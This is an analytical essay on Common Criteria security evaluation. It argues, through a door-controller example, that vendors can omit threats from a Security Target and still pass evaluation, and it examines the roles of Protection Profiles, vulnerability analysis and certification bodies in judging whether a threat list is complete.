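The vendor could also pass by replacing the threat with an assumption. The vendor would delete the same three items and add A.HONEST, the assumption that employees with access to the controller do not alter its log, and OE.HONEST, the objective that the operator gives such access only to employees who can be trusted not to alter the log. A.HONEST is a permitted kind of assumption because it describes people in the surroundings, and it is clear enough for buyers to compare with their own staff. For ASE_OBJ.2-6,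 the vendor can write that OE.HONEST directly upholds A.HONEST, wording the methodology accepts when an objective restates an assumption.

The controller is equally weak in both versions, but the second is fairer to buyers. A careful buyer who reads A.HONEST learns that the log offers no protection against dishonest employees, and may look for another product. With the plain deletion, the buyer would have to notice the omission. The more honest version has no advantage under the units, and it gives the vendor slightly more to write and the evaluator slightly more to examine.

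### Why this works for any threat

The same deletion works in any Security Target, not just the door controller's. If the vendor removes a threat, along with the objectives and requirements that served only that threat, every tracing and sufficiency check that passed before will still pass.

To prove this, call each threat, policy or assumption a declaration. For a declaration d, let N(d) be the set of objectives that trace back to it. For an objective o that the vendor assigns to the product, let Q(o) be the set of functional requirements that trace back to it. A Security Target that passes the units has four properties:

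1. For every declaration d, N(d) is not empty, its members together suffice for d, and each of them contributes.
2. Every objective belongs to N(d) for at least one declaration d.
3. For every objective o for the product, Q(o) is not empty, its members together suffice for o, and each of them contributes.
4. Every functional requirement belongs to Q(o) for at least one objective o.

The vendor now removes a threat t, every objective that belongs to N(t) and to no other N(d), and every functional requirement that served only those objectives.

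For any remaining declaration d, the vendor has kept every objective in N(d), because each serves d and d is not t. N(d) is therefore unchanged, and the evaluator has already accepted its members as sufficient and necessary for d. Property 1 still holds. Property 2 also holds, because the vendor removed every objective that served only t, so each one that remains serves at least one remaining declaration.

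The same reasoning applies to the requirements. If an objective o remains, every requirement in Q(o) serves it and so remains too. Q(o) is therefore unchanged, which preserves property 3. Any requirement that served no remaining objective was removed, which preserves property 4. This completes the proof.

The proof's one premise is that whether N(d) suffices depends only on d and the objectives in N(d). The Common Criteria methodology sets up the test this way, since the evaluator asks whether a threat is dealt with if the product and its surroundings achieve all the objectives that trace back to it. If the argument about T.FORGE implicitly relied on O.PROTECTLOG, the vendor should have linked the two from the start, and then O.PROTECTLOG would not have served T.LOG alone.

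The proof is shorter for a direct rationale Security Target, because the requirements trace directly to threats and policies. Evaluators judge those requirements in the context of the applicable policies and assumptions, which stay the same because the vendor has removed only a threat. The deletion also cannot cause a failure under ASE_SPD.1-2, because the remaining threats keep their agents, assets and adverse actions, or under ASE_REQ.2-18, because removing requirements cannot create a conflict among the rest.

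Replacing the threat with an assumption adds one declaration and one objective that restates it. The new pair satisfies properties 1 and 2 and leaves every other set unchanged.

A vendor can repeat the deletion as often as desired. If the original Security Target lists every threat that matters and passes all these units, each version with one more threat removed also passes, down to one that lists no threats and rests on policies alone. Since complete and badly incomplete lists can all pass, no combination of these tracing and sufficiency units tests completeness. An experienced evaluator may still well notice that a door controller's Security Target contains nothing about the log and mention it to the vendor, but could not fail the Security Target on any of these units for that reason.

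### Where the vendor cannot simply delete

Other parts of the Security Target evaluation do make it harder for a vendor to leave threats out, and the strongest constraint is conformance to a Protection Profile. If the vendor claims to follow a profile for door controllers, evaluators use a separate family, ASE_CCL, to compare the profile's problem definition with the Security Target's. Any product that solves the problem in the Security Target must also solve the one in the profile. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's corrected text says one way to show this is to demonstrate that every event that realizes a threat in the profile also realizes a threat in the Security Target or violates one of the Security Target's policies.

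If the profile contains T.LOG and requires the product to counter it, the vendor cannot just delete it. The vendor also cannot add the assumption about honest employees, because added assumptions may not exclude a threat the profile requires the product to counter. The 2022 methodology already contained this rule, and the Board extended its wording to combinations of profiles. The vendor can still turn T.LOG into a policy, since threats and policies can replace each other here.

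A profile can also make some requirements depend on what the product does. Suppose the profile for door controllers contains a conditional requirement for models that accept commands by radio. A vendor whose controller has a radio must include the requirement, and the evaluator must determine under ASE_REQ.2-18 that the vendor has done so. This gives some protection against convenient omissions, because the product's features decide what goes into the Security Target. But it works only if the profile's author thought of radios. Evaluators assess profiles under parallel families with the same kinds of tracing and sufficiency checks, so the proof applies to profiles too, and a profile's author can drop a threat in the same way.

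Dependencies between requirements are a weaker obstacle. In the standard's catalogue, the requirement for protecting stored audit data depends on the requirement for generating it, because a log must exist before it can be protected. The dependency doesn't run the other way, so the vendor could remove log protection without breaking it. If the vendor instead removed P.AUDIT, O.RECORD and the requirement for generating audit data, but kept T.LOG and the log protection that counters it, the storage requirement would have an unmet dependency. ASE_REQ.2-15 would then fail unless the vendor justified the gap. The vendor may argue that the dependency is unnecessary or not useful, or that the product's environment meets it, since the computer that sends the commands might generate the log.

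The vendor's description of the product can also make it harder to leave out a threat. Under ASE_TSS.1-2, the evaluator compares the vendor's summary of how the product meets its requirements with the product overview and description. If the overview still advertises a "tamper-proof entry log" and no requirement covers the log's protection, the evaluator can call the two inconsistent. The vendor can resolve this by restoring T.LOG, but also by deleting the advertisement or stating that the evaluation does not cover the log's protection. The check is therefore most useful against vendors who want to advertise a feature without having it evaluated. It would not reveal that the threat list omits the flood of network traffic that keeps the door shut during a fire, because the vendor never promised that the door would open under those conditions.

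The component ASE_TSS.2 is an exception to the rule that the vendor supplies the threats. If the vendor selects it, the summary must describe how the product protects itself against interference, logical tampering and bypass, whether or not the vendor listed any such threat. The evaluator expects only a high-level description. The component concerns attacks on the security functions in the Security Target, so if the vendor has taken log protection out, selecting ASE_TSS.2 does not restore it.

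### Sentences that suggest a wider remit

Several sentences in the standard and the methodology could be read as requiring more of evaluators. Under ASE_SPD.1-1, for example, the evaluator determines that the problem definition describes the threats that "must be countered" by the product or its surroundings. If that phrase is read broadly to mean the threats that ought to be countered in actual use, an evaluator could fail the door controller's list for omitting flooding.

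The words "must be countered" are hard to read as a test of completeness. The work unit uses the verb "check", which means a simple comparison that needs no expertise, and nobody can find an omitted threat that way. The evaluator's only evidence is the Security Target, in which the vendor decides what the product and its surroundings must counter. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board also corrected the matching sentence for modules of Protection Profiles, because the original described the module, which is a document, as countering the threats. The Board replaced the module with the product and kept "must be countered" without comment. It might have explained how an evaluator should test for completeness if it had regarded those words as requiring such a test.

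The work units give little support to the remark in Part 1 of the Common Criteria that evaluations "help detect unrealistic assumptions". Only two of the ordinary units for Security Targets deal with the content of an assumption. Under ASE_SPD.1-4, the evaluator judges whether the assumption is clear. Under ASE_OBJ.2-6, the evaluator judges whether the objectives for the operational environment would uphold it *if* the operator achieved them. An evaluator who knows that installers screw these controllers to corridor walls cannot fail A.CABINET under either unit.

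Evaluation can still help with detection in a looser sense. A vendor forced to be specific may have to write that only the security manager holds the key to the cabinet, and the evaluator, the certification body or a buyer can then see how unlikely that is. The methodology also requires the evaluator to check the product's user guidance. The guidance must describe what each kind of user has to do to fulfil the objectives for the surroundings, so OE.CABINET has to appear in it. It must also be reasonable, which rules out unduly onerous demands on the operator. An evaluator who wanted to act against a far-fetched assumption would probably do best to object on that ground. But a locked cabinet costs little, so A.CABINET would most likely pass this check even if most customers ignored the instruction.

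The Common Criteria methodology comes closest to a completeness test in its tracing units. According to these units, if an objective traces back to nothing, either the rationale is incomplete, the security problem definition is incomplete, or the objective has no useful purpose. An evaluator who finds O.PROTECTLOG without a threat may correctly tell the vendor that a threat seems to be missing. But the evaluator cannot insist on this, because the vendor can reply that the objective has no useful purpose and delete it. Neither the evaluator's finding nor the vendor's reply requires any knowledge of the world.

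The wording for direct rationale Security Targets is another reason not to read much into "incomplete". In these Security Targets, functional requirements trace directly to threats and policies, so a requirement that traces to nothing might well point to a missing threat. The Board rewrote the list of possible explanations for this case to include an incomplete rationale, incomplete objectives for the operational environment and a useless requirement, but not an incomplete problem definition.

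The last sentence of this kind, in ASE_REQ.2-17, concerns attackers. Its example of an obvious inconsistency is a Security Target with very capable threat agents and a level of vulnerability analysis that does not protect against them. To apply it, an evaluator has to know roughly what a skilled attacker can do and which attacks each level of analysis would cover. This takes more real-world judgement than the other sentences do, but the evaluator applies that judgement to the attacker described in the document. If the vendor describes the outsider in T.FORGE as an expert with purpose-made equipment and chooses the shallowest analysis, the evaluator should object. The vendor can then pay for a deeper analysis or describe a less capable attacker, such as a curious visitor with a laptop.

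ASE_SPD.1-2 does not require the vendor to state the outsider's skill, so the vendor can also write just "an outsider", which leaves the evaluator little to compare. A vendor who candidly describes the likely attackers may therefore face a longer and more expensive evaluation than a competitor who says nothing about them.

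## Whether vulnerability analysis can catch a threat that was left out

The proof about deleting threats covers only the checks on the Security Target's text. Evaluators also search the product for weaknesses and attack it, and a specialist trying to get past a door controller may well find a threat the vendor never listed. If that discovery could fail the product, the evaluation would still test whether the threat list is complete, but at a later stage.

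Vulnerability analysis falls under the assurance family AVA_VAN, which has five components. The vendor usually gets one of them as part of an assurance level or takes the one a Protection Profile prescribes.

### Where evaluators look

| Component | What the evaluator searches | How | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public information | Looks for known weaknesses | Basic |
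| AVA_VAN.2 | Also the user guidance and design documents | Searches without a set structure | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also part of the source code or hardware drawings | Follows up earlier concerns and takes a representative sample | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | All of the source code or hardware drawings | Follows a plan set in advance, with no sampling | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The same as AVA_VAN.4 | The same as AVA_VAN.4 | High |

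Evaluators judge the threat list from the Security Target alone, but in vulnerability analysis they have to use outside knowledge. According to the Common Criteria methodology, an evaluator at the two lowest levels should know what someone could learn from a security mailing list for the product type. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the search also includes conference proceedings and university research.

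From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, the evaluator considers five general kinds of attack: bypassing a security function, tampering with it, attacking it directly (for instance by guessing passwords), monitoring signals that the product leaks, and exploiting misuse that results from poor guidance. The certification body may add weaknesses typical of the product type. An evaluator reading a design document may also remember a flaw in a similar product, and the methodology allows tests based on that.

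The search extends beyond the boundary the vendor drew around the product. In the Common Criteria (2025) errata, the Maintenance Board requires evaluators from AVA_VAN.2 upwards to search public sources for weaknesses in third-party components delivered with the product and in specific IT products it depends on. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, gave similar advice in *Scheme Note 22* (2022). The door controller's evaluator must now look up known flaws in the soldered-in network module even if the vendor has left that module outside the TOE.

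### Omitted threats that the search does catch

The methodology places no constraints on "the attack method or the attacker's interaction with the TOE" during vulnerability analysis. An evaluator can therefore try attacks that are not in the threat list.

The vendor's description of T.FORGE, the threat of a forged command, may not mention that an outsider could record an unlock command and replay it. If the functional requirement is that the lock opens only when an authenticated sender requests it, the replayed command violates that requirement and the evaluator can fail the controller. If the vendor wrote only that the controller verifies the credential in each command, the result is less clear, because the replayed command contains a valid credential.

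A better example is the secret unlocking code planted by one of the vendor's programmers, which no longer fits naturally on the threat list. The methodology's annex on vulnerability assessment lists back doors as a way to bypass security and includes a suggested method for finding them. The evaluator runs the product's external interfaces in a debugging mode, notes which parts of the code never run, and reads those parts. If the planted code opens the lock without authentication, it breaks a declared requirement even though nobody declared the threat.

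In both examples, the vendor left out a method of attack but had already promised to prevent its result, an unlocking that no authenticated sender requested.

### How evaluators score an attack

A successful attack causes the product to fail only if the attacker level covered by the chosen component is high enough to carry it out. Evaluators rate the "attack potential" that an attack requires by adding points for five factors.

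Suppose every door controller leaves the factory with the same secret key. An outsider buys one, extracts the key from its chip and uses it to forge commands to controllers in other buildings. The cabinet does not help, because the attacker opens a unit of their own. One plausible scoring is as follows:

| Factor | Values in the published table | Copying the key |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and mount the attack | From 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Two weeks to a month: 4 |
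| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | | **15** |

Totals up to 9 count as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as beyond High. At 15 points the attack is Moderate, so the controller fails under AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 but can still pass under the three lower components.

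Small changes in judgement can alter the verdict. If the evaluator thinks a proficient person could extract the key, the total drops to 12 and the controller also fails AVA_VAN.3. If someone publishes the key, a layman with a laptop can forge commands within a day, and the controller fails at every level. Scores therefore go out of date, which is one reason CSEC asks for a new search of the vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed before the final report.

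The Common Criteria methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and lets certification bodies adjust them. Its worked example contains a scoring error. In it, an attacker guesses a pass number of at least four digits at a terminal that allows 60 tries an hour. There are 5,026 permitted four-digit numbers, so the attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. The annex scores this at 1 point, but the time alone earns 1 point and the "easy" access it mentions should add another. The error does not change the verdict, since either total fails every component.

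The table also leaves out motivation, because the drafters found it hard to derive the probability of an attack from an attacker's motivation. It gives no points for harm either. The score measures how difficult an attack is, so an attack that traps people in a burning building could score the same as one that opens a stationery cupboard.

### When a successful attack does not fail the product

Here are four attacks on the door controller, evaluated under AVA_VAN.3. The vendor has declared the locked cabinet as an assumption and worded the authentication requirement broadly enough to cover replay.

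| Attack | Breaks a declared requirement? | Works if the cabinet is locked? | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider replays an unlock command | Yes | Yes | 5 (Basic) | The product fails |
| An outsider copies the shared key | Yes | Yes | 15 (Moderate) | The evaluator reports a residual vulnerability |
| A passer-by opens the casing and bridges two wires | Yes | No | Not exploitable | The evaluator excludes it and records why |
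| An outsider floods the network and the door stays shut | No | Yes | Not scored | It drops out |

Vulnerability analysis excludes flooding because of how the standard defines a vulnerability. Part 1 of the Common Criteria defines it as a weakness that can be used to violate the functional requirements, and the definitions of potential, exploitable and residual vulnerabilities all depend on the same condition. For each weakness in the technical report, the evaluator must name the functional requirement that the product does not meet, and there would be none to name for a door that stays shut.

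A competent evaluator may well flood the door controller with traffic, since the methodology's annex lists "swamping a network, or individual hosts, with traffic" among the things to consider under tampering. The product could fail if the overloaded controller starts accepting commands without checking the sender, which violates the authentication requirement, or opens the door without writing the log entry, which violates the requirement on audit data. But if the controller merely stops responding and people cannot get out, the evaluator has found no vulnerability in the standard's sense.

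Deleting T.LOG, the threat of an employee altering the entry log, has the same effect. Suppose maintenance staff open the cabinet as part of their job, and one of them can rewrite the log with a service cable. While the Security Target includes the requirement to protect stored entries, an evaluator who finds this weakness can fail the controller. Once the vendor removes the threat, its objective and its requirement, the evaluator can no longer fail the controller for the same attack.

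Bridging the wires breaks a declared requirement, since the lock opens without an authenticated command. If the controller were on a corridor wall, the attack might score 4 points, 3 for a proficient attacker and 1 for easy access, which would fail the controller even under AVA_VAN.1. But the evaluator may discard a weakness if measures in the declared environment make it unexploitable. The methodology's example is restricting physical access to authorized users, which is almost exactly what the cabinet does. The entry for access in the scoring table then becomes "none", meaning that the attack cannot be carried out.

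An evaluator who doubts that the controller will be in a locked cabinet has one textual argument left. According to the annex, the reasoning behind "none" does not apply where the product's physical environment is unknown, and nobody knows for certain where customers mount these controllers. The argument would probably fail, because the vendor has declared the environment and evaluators must treat assumptions as true. The evaluator's reason for excluding the attack goes into the technical report, which the laboratory submits to the certification body. A buyer who reads only the Security Target learns that the controller needs a locked cabinet, but not that a passer-by can open the door with a piece of wire if there is no cabinet.

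It is unclear whether the wires also count as a residual vulnerability, but the product does not fail either way. The definition in Part 1 requires an attacker with greater attack potential than the vendor anticipated, whereas the passer-by needs only a building without a cabinet. However, the reporting unit in the methodology classes every reported weakness as "exploitable" or "residual", which leaves no other category for the wires.

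The copied key is the standard case of a residual vulnerability. It breaks a declared requirement in the declared operational environment, but the attack takes more effort than AVA_VAN.3 covers. The evaluator must report it but does not have to test it if analysis supports the suspicion.

Under AVA_VAN.2, the copied key would be a weakness two categories above the level that the product must resist. The methodology's text for AVA_VAN.2 still requires the evaluator to report such weaknesses. A CSEC note written a few months before CC:2022 appeared requires evaluators to report only those in the next category up, on the grounds that they typically will not recognize more demanding ones. Under that rule, a vendor who describes the attacker only as "an outsider" could keep the copied key out of the report by choosing AVA_VAN.2 instead of AVA_VAN.3.

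The standard itself excludes weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm from vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), although evaluators check elsewhere that the vendor has implemented the algorithm correctly. AVA_VAN therefore does not cover an attack in which an outsider forges commands by exploiting a weak algorithm, even though the attack may break the authentication requirement in practice.

### Shared attack catalogues

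How much an evaluator finds depends on what they know. Some industries pool that knowledge, so a laboratory does not have to rely on the vendor or on what its own staff remember.

The smartcard industry has done this for a long time. Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* describes an informal group of chip makers, card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers that aimed to make evaluations comparable. Its successor is the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) credits the subgroup's members alongside government agencies from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) uses experience from past evaluations to adapt the methodology's scoring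 to these products. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) brings the same work into EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria.

The scoring is based on a shared collection of attack methods. Schröder's *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* explains how the subgroup derived example scores from that collection. The examples use theoretical designs, partly to protect hardware developers' property, so they cannot show how a particular chip behaves. When analysis of the actual design is not enough, evaluators must also run penetration tests, and they must demonstrate an attack to show that it applies to the product.

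Catalogues also exist outside the smartcard industry. PSA Certified, a separate certification scheme for connected devices and their chips, has one that would be closer to the door controller. PSA Certified (2024) lists eleven organizations as authors, including the chip designer Arm and several evaluation laboratories. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) is a later edition for public release.

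These catalogues are the best feature of vulnerability analysis for catching omitted threats. A vendor cannot keep evaluators from considering an attack by leaving it out if every laboratory has it in a catalogue. An evaluator with a catalogue for door controllers would try replayed commands and copied keys whether or not the vendor had thought of them.

But a catalogue gives evaluators more attacks to try without changing what counts as a successful one. Suppose the catalogue for door controllers has an entry on flooding the network to keep a door shut. The evaluator carries out the attack and the door stays shut, but the attack does not count as successful because the Security Target does not require the door to open. An industry could fix this by putting the requirement into a Protection Profile, but then the people who write the profile, rather than the evaluator, would be judging which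 threats matter.

Catalogues also contain only what their members have discovered and agreed to share. They work best for product types that many laboratories examine, and there may be no catalogue for a new kind of product.

### How much of the threat list this tests

The product fails if the evaluator finds an attack that violates a functional requirement in the Security Target, works in the declared surroundings, and scores no higher than the maximum the chosen AVA_VAN component covers. The evaluator comes up with the attacks, but the vendor writes the requirements and the description of the surroundings. The vendor also chooses the AVA_VAN component, unless a Protection Profile fixes it.

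The deletion argument therefore extends to vulnerability analysis. If the vendor removes a threat along with the requirements that served only that threat, R becomes smaller. Every attack that violates the smaller set also violates the original one, so a product that would have passed with the longer list still passes, given the same attacks and scores. A product that would have failed may now pass, as the controller with the service cable does. The vendor benefits in the same way from adding an assumption, which narrows E, or choosing a lower component, which reduces k.

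Vulnerability analysis catches an omitted threat only if carrying out that threat would break a requirement that is still listed. It therefore tests whether the vendor has anticipated the ways someone could bring about the results the product is supposed to prevent, but not whether the vendor has named all the results that matter. The methodology's annex, like clause 7.1 of the standard, leaves the risk assessment behind the threat list out of scope.

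A good reason to tie attacks to declared requirements is that an attack needs a definition of success. If a lock stays shut when somebody floods the network with traffic, that is right for a vault and wrong for a fire exit, and an evaluator who has only the controller cannot tell which the customer has. This argument shows that someone must decide which results matter before testing begins, but not that the vendor should decide.

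Attackers do not have to stay within the vendor's definition either. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) contrast an evaluation, in which user behaviour and configuration are defined in advance, with an attempt to break a device by any means, including phishing and attacks on the surrounding IT. An outsider could phish the building manager and open the door by sending an unlock command from the manager's account, even though the controller meets every requirement in its Security Target.

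An evaluator who notices that people could be trapped can still raise it in an observation report, the methodology's means of requesting clarification or identifying a problem. But if the vendor does nothing, the vulnerability analysis gives the evaluator no grounds to fail the product. The methodology instructs evaluators to ask, after some penetration tests, whether the vendor's documents are "incorrect or incomplete," but only when a suspected weakness turns out not to exist. It has no matching instruction for an attack that succeeds without breaking any declared requirement.

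## Who judges the threat list if the evaluator does not

If the vendor's threat list leaves out the flood of network traffic that keeps the door shut during a fire, the evaluator has no grounds to fail the door controller for that omission. That leaves Protection Profile writers, the certification body and the buyer, who might catch it. A vendor who follows published guidance on deriving threats might also avoid it.

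### How far a profile binds the vendor

A vendor who claims conformance to a Protection Profile can no longer choose threats freely. The profile's author demands one of three types of conformance, and the type determines how much choice the vendor keeps. Let P be the set of threats in the profile and D, as before, the set the vendor declares.

Under *exact* conformance, D equals P, apart from threats that the author has marked as optional. Under *strict* conformance, D must contain all of P, and the vendor may add more. *Demonstrable* conformance is similar, except that the vendor may word things differently as long as the result is equivalent or more demanding. Suppose a profile for door controllers contains T.LOG, the threat of an employee altering the entry log, and requires the product to counter it:

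| Conformance | Can the vendor drop T.LOG? | Can the vendor add flooding? | Can the vendor assume honest employees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrable | No, but may reword it | Yes | No |
| Strict | No | Yes | No |
| Exact | No | Only if the profile offers it as an option | No |

Exact conformance stops a vendor from dropping T.LOG, which the tracing checks cannot do. But it also stops vendors from adding threats, so a vendor who learns about the fire problem after the profile is published cannot declare it. According to Part 1 of the Common Criteria, exact conformance suits a sponsor who wants evidence that products meet the profile's requirements and make no additional claims. Certificates under the same profile then cover nearly the same threats, which makes products easier to compare.

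When D equals P, the profile's author determines how complete the threat list is for every product of the type. Vendors have to deal with flooding, for example, only if the author thought of it, so if the author missed it, every certified door controller has the same gap.

Authors can leave some room for differences between customers through optional requirements, which can bring their own threats, and through PP-Modules, which add requirements to a base profile. A module can also turn an assumption into a threat. For example, the base profile for door controllers might assume a locked cabinet, and a module for controllers mounted in the open might replace that assumption with the threat of a passer-by opening the casing.

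The author of an exact-conformance profile also decides which modules and other profiles vendors may combine with it, and nobody may write a new profile that claims conformance to it. A hospital group that wanted to add flooding to the threat list would have to either persuade the author to accept its module or write its own profile from scratch.

### Evaluating a profile repeats the same checks

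Laboratories can evaluate profiles as well as products. According to Part 1 of the Common Criteria, a Security Target based on an evaluated profile carries much less risk of "errors, ambiguities, or gaps". A reader could easily take "gaps" to include missing threats.

The work units do not support that reading. The four units for a profile's problem definition repeat those for a Security Target almost word for word, and the Common Criteria methodology again lists only the document as evidence. The methodology has no check for threats the author forgot. It includes a check for omissions only where the author has defined a new kind of requirement, in which case the evaluator confirms that the author has not overlooked any applicable dependencies.

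Once a profile has been evaluated, fewer people may read its threat list critically. The 2004 methodology (Common Criteria, 2004) allowed an evaluator to reuse the results of a profile's evaluation, including those for the threats, when evaluating a Security Target that relied on the profile. Reuse makes sense for tracing, because a rationale that held in the profile still holds when a vendor copies it, but it also removes a chance for someone to notice that the list omits a threat such as fire.

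Part 1 acknowledges that evaluating a profile or Security Target typically takes knowledge of the sector. It refers to ISO/IEC 19896-3 for evaluators' competence, but notes that this standard covers only basic methodology and not how to assess sector knowledge. Someone who evaluates a profile for door controllers should therefore know how people use doors, but the Common Criteria sets no rule for checking this knowledge.

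### Who writes the profiles

So the judgement about threats is largely up to the profile's authors, whose independence from vendors varies a lot. The Common Criteria describes three typical sponsors of a profile: a community of users seeking consensus, one or more developers who want a minimum baseline for their type of product, and an organization, such as a government or large corporation, specifying what it will buy. ANSSI's *Common Criteria Certification* (2022) gives banking, healthcare and transport as examples of communities that may share a profile.

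An interior ministry that buys door controllers will suffer if its profile omits a threat, so it has a reason to look for omissions. A group of manufacturers writing a profile has a reason to list fewer threats, because its members must build protection against each one. Evaluators apply the same work units to both profiles, and the standard lets those who maintain profile catalogues set their own criteria for admission. A profile normally names its sponsor, so buyers can at least see whose list they are relying on.

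In the textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability*, the security researcher Ross Anderson (2020) argues that vendors abuse this freedom by sponsoring profiles to rig the market and writing them "to cover the things they can do easily". For example, they might have a laboratory evaluate the code that starts a device but leave out most of the operating system. On this account, if manufacturers of door controllers had all solved authentication but not flooding, they would write a profile about authentication.

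Firms can also gain by making demands stricter. Anderson describes smartcard makers pushing laboratories to require, at the highest level of vulnerability analysis, that developers work on systems cut off from outside networks. This burdens ordinary IT companies that rely on cloud services and protects the smartcard makers from competing products. Smartcard profiles also emphasized keeping the chip's design secret, although knowing the design was irrelevant to most actual attacks, which used probing or measurements of power consumption. A long threat list may therefore reflect what suits its sponsors rather than which threats are realistic.

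Collaborative Protection Profiles began to appear in 2015 to try to address such complaints. Firms in an industry write a single profile for each class of device, with input from governments and academics, in the hope that competitors will stop using evaluations against each other. The technical community for dedicated security components is one such group.

A firm in such a group has some reason to propose threats that its own product handles better than its rivals' do, which should make the list more complete. But no firm gains by proposing a threat that none of their products can handle. If every manufacturer's controller stops responding under heavy traffic, only the government and academic members have much reason to propose flooding as a threat, and whether it makes the list depends on how much influence they have.

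Anderson concludes that vendor interests have completely captured the system outside Europe. One of his examples is a certified fax machine that does not encrypt faxes and behaves just as one would expect a fax machine to. He relies on examples and on complaints he heard in the industry, and does not count the threats that profiles omit. I think this is good evidence that profiles omit threats, but weak evidence of how often they do.

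The best reply to Anderson starts from a note in Part 1, which makes a profile's author responsible for ensuring that it is not "overly onerous" because the standard does not recognize partial conformance. A vendor who misses one requirement cannot claim the profile at all. If no controller on the market can keep a door working during a flood of traffic, a profile that required it would leave buyers with no certified controllers. A modest profile that several products meet at least sets a common minimum.

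This is a fair reason not to make the product counter a threat, but a poor reason to leave the threat off the list. The author could list flooding and assign it to the product's surroundings, with an objective that the building's operator fit a mechanical release on the inside of the door. Vendors could still conform, and buyers would learn that they cannot rely on the controller alone in a fire.

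### When a certification body can refuse

The 2004 Common Criteria methodology explicitly left one decision of this kind to certification bodies. Suppose the door controller's vendor assigned every threat to the surroundings, with a firewall to stop forged commands and trustworthy staff to protect the log, so that the product itself had no security work to do. The methodology accepted this as a valid way to write a Security Target, but said the product would be "of questionable utility" and that certifying it was "a scheme issue", meaning each national scheme had to decide for itself. The matching step for profiles in the current methodology no longer includes this remark.

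Part 1 of the current standard mentions that a scheme can decline to carry out an evaluation, but the passage is about a Security Target that calls for evaluation methods the scheme has not approved, not one with a poor threat list.

France has a much firmer rule. Under article 2 of the *Décret n°2002-535 du 18 avril 2002*, as consolidated in February 2010, the sponsor of an evaluation first sends a file to ANSSI, the French certification body. ANSSI considers whether the sponsor has defined the security objectives in a relevant way, given the standards, technical rules and good practice that apply when the evaluation begins. If it thinks not, it notifies the sponsor that it cannot certify the product on the basis of that file. ANSSI's page, updated in November 2023, still names the decree as the framework for French certification.

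This differs from everything in the methodology because ANSSI compares the vendor's document with something the vendor did not write. If an accepted standard for electric locks requires doors to open in an emergency, ANSSI could find that objectives which ignore emergencies are not relevantly defined. If good practice for access control includes protecting the log, ANSSI could also object to a document from which the vendor had deleted T.LOG, even though both documents would pass the work units.

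The rule is a limited test of completeness. ANSSI has to act only if it *considers* the objectives inadequate, and the decree does not specify how closely it must examine them. Published standards and good practice also lag behind new kinds of product, so there may be nothing to compare those products' objectives with. Under article 9, France gives certificates from other EU countries the same value as its own if the procedures are comparable and offer equivalent guarantees. A sponsor whom ANSSI turns away may then be able to get an equally valid certificate elsewhere.

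ANSSI is independent of the vendor, but the vendor still controls much of the rest of the process. The sponsor chooses the laboratory, agrees the security objectives and the price with it, and can end the evaluation at any time. Either side can take a dispute to a steering committee, which is chaired by the secretary general for defence and national security and includes representatives of 13 ministries.

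The decree also lets ANSSI add any warning to its certification report that it thinks useful for security reasons. Instead of refusing to certify the door controller, ANSSI could certify it and warn that the evaluation did not cover fires. But the sponsor decides whether anyone else sees the report, so the buyers who most need the warning might never read it.

The American scheme, NIAP, has for years accepted a product only if the vendor claims exact conformance to a profile that NIAP has approved. This leaves the individual vendor almost no control over the threat list. NIAP judges the threats when it approves the profile, and nobody has to judge them again for each product.

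The European Commission set up EUCC, the EU's scheme based on the Common Criteria, by regulation in January 2024. According to recital 5 of the regulation, a certification body should assess whether the chosen assurance level is appropriate and ensure that it matches the risk of the product's intended use. This is broader than the evaluator's task under the ordinary work unit, where the evaluator has to accept any coherent explanation for the choice of assurance requirements.

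To apply recital 5, a certification body needs a view of the risk. It could rely on the security problem in the Security Target, which recital 6 describes as the place where the vendor sets out the intended use and its risks. But then a vendor who deletes threats makes the product look less risky and may justify a shallower evaluation. If the body instead uses its own knowledge of door controllers, it has a good chance of noticing that the vendor has left something out. Even then, under recital 5 it judges the depth of the evaluation, not the list. Recitals also only explain a regulation's binding articles and do not impose duties.

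Under the same recital, applicants should relate their choice of assurance level to article 51 of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which sets security objectives for all European certification schemes. Vendors cannot remove any of these objectives, but the objectives are general and do not mention doors.

Profiles also have a formal place in EUCC. Under the definitions in the version consolidated in January 2025, certification bodies can issue certificates for profiles as well as products (European Commission, 2025). A vendor can ignore a profile that is only recommended and write its own threat list, so it matters which profiles are mandatory. In August 2025, Eurosmart (2025), the smartcard industry's association, asked for one annex to list the mandatory profiles explicitly, at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis, and for another to cover the recommended ones.

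Eurosmart also wants new versions of the scheme's supporting technical documents to apply only to evaluations that begin after their publication. This would spare vendors and laboratories a lot of rework. But if a new version described a new attack, a laboratory halfway through an evaluation would not have to consider it.

The scheme allows for threats that change after certification. Under the December 2025 amendment (European Commission, 2025), major changes include changes in the product's environment that may reduce assurance, and a new threat environment can require a fresh assessment of a certified product or profile. A product that fails loses its certificate. A burglary technique that defeats the controller's authentication could therefore lead to withdrawal, but flooding might not if the laboratory reassesses the product against the old Security Target.

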